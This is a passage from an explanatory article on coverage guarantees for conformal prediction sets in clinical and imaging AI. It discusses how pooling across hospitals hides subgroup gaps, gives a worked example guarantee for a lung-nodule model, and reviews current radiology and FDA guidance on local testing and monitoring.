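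Hospitals differ in what they measure. For each split of the data, You et al. chose the measurement whose availability varied most between sites, such as urine output. They then set separate thresholds for patients with and without that measurement on record. An imaging department could do the same with a header field that is often blank.

They judged the result by the worst-group gap, the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90% coverage. With patients pooled across test sites, the separate thresholds reduced this gap in all six combinations of dataset and model, by a median of 1.9 percentage points. In the main dataset, the gain was smaller when they computed the gap within each of 76 hospitals and averaged the results:

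| Model | Reduction in gap, pooled | Reduction in gap, within hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.91 points | 0.45 points |
| Neural network | 1.17 points | 0.04 points |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.34 points | −0.23 points |

For the boosted trees, the pooled gain turned into a loss, although both could be due to chance. The separate thresholds changed the prediction sets of only about 1% of patients for this model.

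Cancellation explains most of the shrinkage for the other two models. You and colleagues illustrate it with two invented hospitals, each with equal numbers of patients in the two groups. Separate thresholds give this coverage:

| | Measurement recorded | Measurement missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 80% | 100% |
| Hospital 2 | 100% | 80% |
| Both together | 90% | 90% |

The pooled gap is zero, but each hospital has a group with only 80% coverage. The coverage shortfall at one hospital cancels out the excess at the other.

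Weighting explains the reversal for the boosted trees. Pooled coverage for a group gives more weight to hospitals with more patients in that group. Suppose each hospital in the example has 1,000 patients, but the measurement is recorded for 200 at hospital 1 and 800 at hospital 2. Pooled coverage for patients with the measurement is then (160 + 800)/1,000, or 96%. If the measurement is instead recorded for 800 at hospital 1 and 200 at hospital 2, pooled coverage is (640 + 200)/1,000, or 84%. In both cases, coverage for these patients is 80% at hospital 1 and 100% at hospital 2.

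These effects can reverse a comparison of two methods. In the original example, if hospital 1 supplies 80% of the patients, a single threshold has the smaller pooled gap (5.2 points against 6.0), but separate thresholds have the smaller average gap within hospitals (10.0 points against 10.8).

Figures for individual hospitals are also unreliable when they are based on too few patients. With 100 test patients in each of two groups, chance alone would produce an average worst-group gap of about 3.4 points, even if true coverage were exactly 90% in both.

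Pooling outcomes can hide a larger failure. For the boosted trees in the main dataset, overall coverage with separate thresholds was 89.5%, but the sets included death for only 16% of the patients who died. Calibrating by both predicted risk and outcome raised that 16% to 91%, though 64% of the sets then contained both outcomes and were therefore uninformative to the doctor.

### A guarantee written out

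A useful guarantee has to state what it averages over, as well as which changes it allows. Here is one for an invented lung-nodule model at a hospital with two CT scanners:

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults whom doctors at this hospital refer for chest CT and who have a nodule of 6–30 mm. Children and patients of the mobile screening unit are excluded. |
| Scanners | Scanners A and B, with the software versions, protocols and reconstruction kernels listed in the appendix, and later versions within the permitted changes. |
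| Promise | At least 90% of prediction sets contain the diagnosis established by biopsy or two years of follow-up. |
| Permitted changes | Any change in the share of patients on each scanner. On either scanner, any change that raises true-diagnosis scores by at most 0.5, except in up to 2% of patients, whose scores may change by any amount. |
| Averaging | Over all eligible patients, for the threshold now in use, with 95% confidence in the calibration sample. There is no promise for a single diagnosis, age group or patient. |
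| Evidence | 1,000 calibration patients on each scanner. The largest rise in scores in nine past upgrades was 0.4. In a local test, the sets were correct for 392 of 400 randomly chosen patients. |
| Events that void it | A new scanner model or reconstruction kernel, a change in the software that prepares images, a new referral route, a new diagnostic standard, or 50 or more failures in the yearly test of 400 patients. |

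To support this promise, the hospital takes the 938th-lowest of the 1,000 scores on each scanner, adds 0.5 to the higher of the two and uses the result as its threshold. It can be 97.5% confident that at least 92% of patients on a given scanner score below that scanner's 938th score, and therefore 95% confident that this holds for both scanners. Subtracting the 2% allowance gives the promised 90%.

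Until a shift occurs, coverage is well above 90%, as the local test shows. With the wrong-label scores assumed in the earlier examples, the prediction sets contain about one wrong label on average, compared with 0.33 at the ordinary threshold. The hospital might decide that this is too many wrong labels, accept a smaller class of shifts, and recalibrate more often.

Staff can't observe a rise in scores directly, so the last row of the table lists events they can notice. After switching to a new kernel, for example, the hospital would stop relying on the coverage guarantee until it had tested the sets on new patients. A permitted software upgrade still needs an early test, because it may differ from the nine past upgrades.

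### What current guidance asks for

Professional guidance covers several of these items but leaves hospitals to set the numbers. The most detailed recent example is the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued jointly with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine in 2026. The version put to the College's council recommends a test on local images of varying quality from various manufacturers, scanner models and protocols. It also recommends that departments agree on acceptable performance before the test, and that afterwards they monitor accuracy, calibration, drift and subgroup results and decide who may take a product offline.

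It gives no sample size and no numerical limit, so a department could follow it with a test on 20 patients, which would provide very little information about coverage. It also doesn't recommend listing the changes under which the test result remains valid. The College describes its practice parameters as educational tools, not as rules or a legal standard of care.

British advice is similar but less detailed. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI Deployment Fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) recommends recording initial performance for later comparison and planning how to gather local evidence, monitor performance and respond to safety problems.

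In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance for manufacturers in January 2025. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, it includes recommendations on how and when manufacturers should describe their plans for monitoring a product after sale. The FDA has since issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer get specified updates to its model authorised in advance. The manufacturer must validate the updates and carry them out exactly as planned, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Such a plan resembles a class of shifts, since both list permitted changes beforehand. But the plan covers changes to the model, and a hospital can replace its scanner while the model stays the same.

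The American College of Radiology also runs a recognition programme for departments that use AI. According to AHRA, an association of imaging managers, recognition is based on a department's own statement that it has the right procedures in place. Fornell reports in *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* that the College's monitoring registry, Assess-AI, collects AI results, de-identified radiology reports and image header data, and helps departments detect drift.

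A registry of this kind could supply far more cases than one hospital can label, along with the scanner details needed to leave out one site at a time. But it compares the model's results with labels taken from radiologists' reports, so if the radiologist and the model both miss a cancer, the registry counts the case as agreement. A hospital whose guarantee refers to biopsy results therefore still has to collect some of those results itself.
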